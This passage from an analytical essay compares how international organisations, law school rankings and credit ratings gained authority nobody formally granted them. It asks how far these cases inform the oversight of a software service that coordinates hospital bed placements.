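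Large international organisations rarely die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 cases since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant state, which often returns after reforms. President Trump's order of January 2026 will test this on a larger scale, because it directed the United States to leave 66 organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026).

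### A magazine's list of law schools

Members of international organisations can refuse, renegotiate or leave. American law schools have no such relationship with *U.S. News & World Report*, a magazine that ranks them for prospective students. The magazine has never had any power over whom they admit or how they spend their money.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder began studying the effects of the law school rankings in 2003. According to Obermann Center (2013), the rankings started in the 1980s but schools took them seriously only from the mid-1990s, and the pair had conducted about 170 interviews by 2013. Inside Higher Ed reports that an earlier article drew on administrators at 75 law schools, dozens of prospective students and 15 years of admissions data. The administrators spoke anonymously, which matters because a dean has little to gain by publicly admitting to managing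 the numbers.

Espeland and Sauder found that schools had reorganised themselves around the formula. The formula included the median score of new students on the law school admission test, so to keep a median of 165, a school had to balance every student it admitted below that score with one above it. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count at the time. Schools also spent heavily promoting themselves to the academics and lawyers who rated their reputations. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* describes this spending as a kind of "arms race" and notes that the rankings affected even trivial decisions.

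Interviews cannot show exactly how much of this the rankings caused, because deans may blame a magazine for choices that budgets or competition would have forced anyway. But it is hard to think of a reason other than the rankings for moving students to where the formula did not count them.

The schools needed applicants, donors and employers, and those people read the magazine's list. A dean who ignored it would have lost good students to schools that took it into account. This route to real authority differs from the one in the claim because the schools depended on third parties who followed the magazine, not on its advice. The hospital service could gain influence in the same way if insurers began paying hospitals according to its forecasts.

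In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard said they would stop giving data to U.S. News & World Report for its rankings, and more than 40 law schools eventually joined them. They objected that the ranking formula penalised schools for helping poorer students and supporting careers in public service. The magazine responded by ranking schools on figures that the American Bar Association already required them to publish. It also gave less weight to reputation surveys and more to graduates' employment and bar exam results, and stopped penalising schools for some of the public-interest fellowships they fund. Schools that had withdrawn still appeared in the next list, with Yale tied for first place.

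The protest therefore changed the formula, but the schools were still subject to it. Some of the changes probably helped applicants, who care more about finding a job than about what professors elsewhere think of a school. A hospital that left the placement service would be in a stronger position than Yale, because the service would no longer have information on which of the hospital's beds were free.

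### Ratings that regulators wrote into law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Like SCHUFA with its consumer scores, the agencies have long maintained that investors make their own decisions. American regulators gave these opinions legal force. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the rating manuals, and in 1975 they began using ratings from recognised agencies to set how much capital stockbrokers had to hold. After that, a downgrade could force a stockbroker to hold more capital even if its managers thought the agency was wrong.

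Regulators expressly gave credit ratings authority, but they did so one rule at a time, and the total became clear only when federal agencies had to count the references. After ratings on mortgage securities proved badly wrong in the financial crisis, section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required each agency to find every reference to ratings in its regulations, remove it and substitute another standard, as *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011) explains. The Federal Reserve alone found 46 references in its rules, according to CLMR's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*.

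Regulators took much longer to remove references to credit ratings from their rules than Congress took to write the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the removal. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reports that the ban, 24 lines in an 848-page act, delayed U.S. adoption of international rules on bank capital because those rules relied on ratings. In June 2023, 13 years after the act, the Securities and Exchange Commission was still replacing references to ratings. Lizarraga (2023), one of its commissioners, supported a new standard that used models of credit risk.

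The main difficulty was finding a substitute for credit ratings. Regulators wrote their own definitions of creditworthiness, required models or hired other firms to make the judgement. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Office of Financial Research, 2016) notes that each approach has its own challenges. State insurance regulators, for example, had already replaced one private adviser with another when they hired the investment company PIMCO to assess mortgage securities. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) also stresses how hard it was to find an alternative that everyone would accept.

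Mollengarden criticises the reform more fundamentally. Congress believed that investors relied too heavily on ratings, but it responded by changing what regulators wrote. A pension fund can still promise its members to buy only highly rated bonds, and a bank can consult a rating when it decides whether a bond meets the new definition. The three largest agencies still account for more than nine in ten ratings outstanding in the United States. This share measures use rather than reliance, so it does not prove that the reform failed. But regulators can stop requiring investors to follow rating agencies far more easily than they can provide an alternative that investors trust.

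### Conditions for growth and reversal

Coordinating bodies gained authority most easily where their founding purpose was open-ended and each extension seemed to complete work already under way. It also helped if few outsiders were paying attention. Governments approved most of the growth in formal powers, so that growth doesn't count as authority the bodies were not given. That description better fits cases where nobody decided on the total effect, such as refugee definitions and law school rankings.

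Pushback worked best when somebody could stop the joint work by refusing to take part, as de Gaulle did, and had a specific decision to oppose. Mugabe had such a decision in the tribunal's ruling against Zimbabwe. The deans did not, because admissions policy was rewritten gradually, and they took more than two decades to organise a protest. In the hospital example, ten thousand recommendations that slowly emptied a ward might not provoke the fight that a single recommendation to close it probably would.

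Reversal also depended on having an existing alternative. Britain still had a parliament and a civil service that could make its own laws, but regulators who removed credit ratings from their rules had to invent another way to judge bonds. Even successful resistance usually left much of the arrangement in place. Where members recovered nearly all their powers, they did so by abolishing or leaving the organisation, which was slow and disruptive unless the organisation was small or already failing.

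### How far the comparison carries to software

Of the 76 organisations, 44 gained delegated authority, all through agreements between governments. The claim is about authority gained without such an agreement, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often coordinating systems will gain it. Nobody has scored a comparable sample for real authority, so history can show that the process happens and can stop, but not how often.

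Rankings and credit ratings are the closest parallels, because in both a company collects information about many organisations and publishes a judgement that others act on. But neither coordinates the organisations it judges. The hospital service has to avoid promising one bed to two patients, whereas a magazine's law school ranking is unaffected if two schools admit the same student. Hospitals can therefore disrupt the whole arrangement by rejecting the service's advice, a power the law schools never had.

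Treaty changes also take years and leave a public record, so opponents have time to notice them. An operator can change overnight how much weight the service gives to travel distance, in all twenty hospitals and without telling anyone. The hospitals could reverse the change just as quickly if they controlled the setting. Ending an international organisation, by contrast, may mean dismissing hundreds of staff.

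Foreign ministries keep their own experts even when an international secretariat drafts most of the documents, and those experts' careers depend on reading the drafts critically. A hospital that adopts the service to save two salaries has no such expert left, so the duty manager would have to question a recommendation at two in the morning, with an ambulance waiting.
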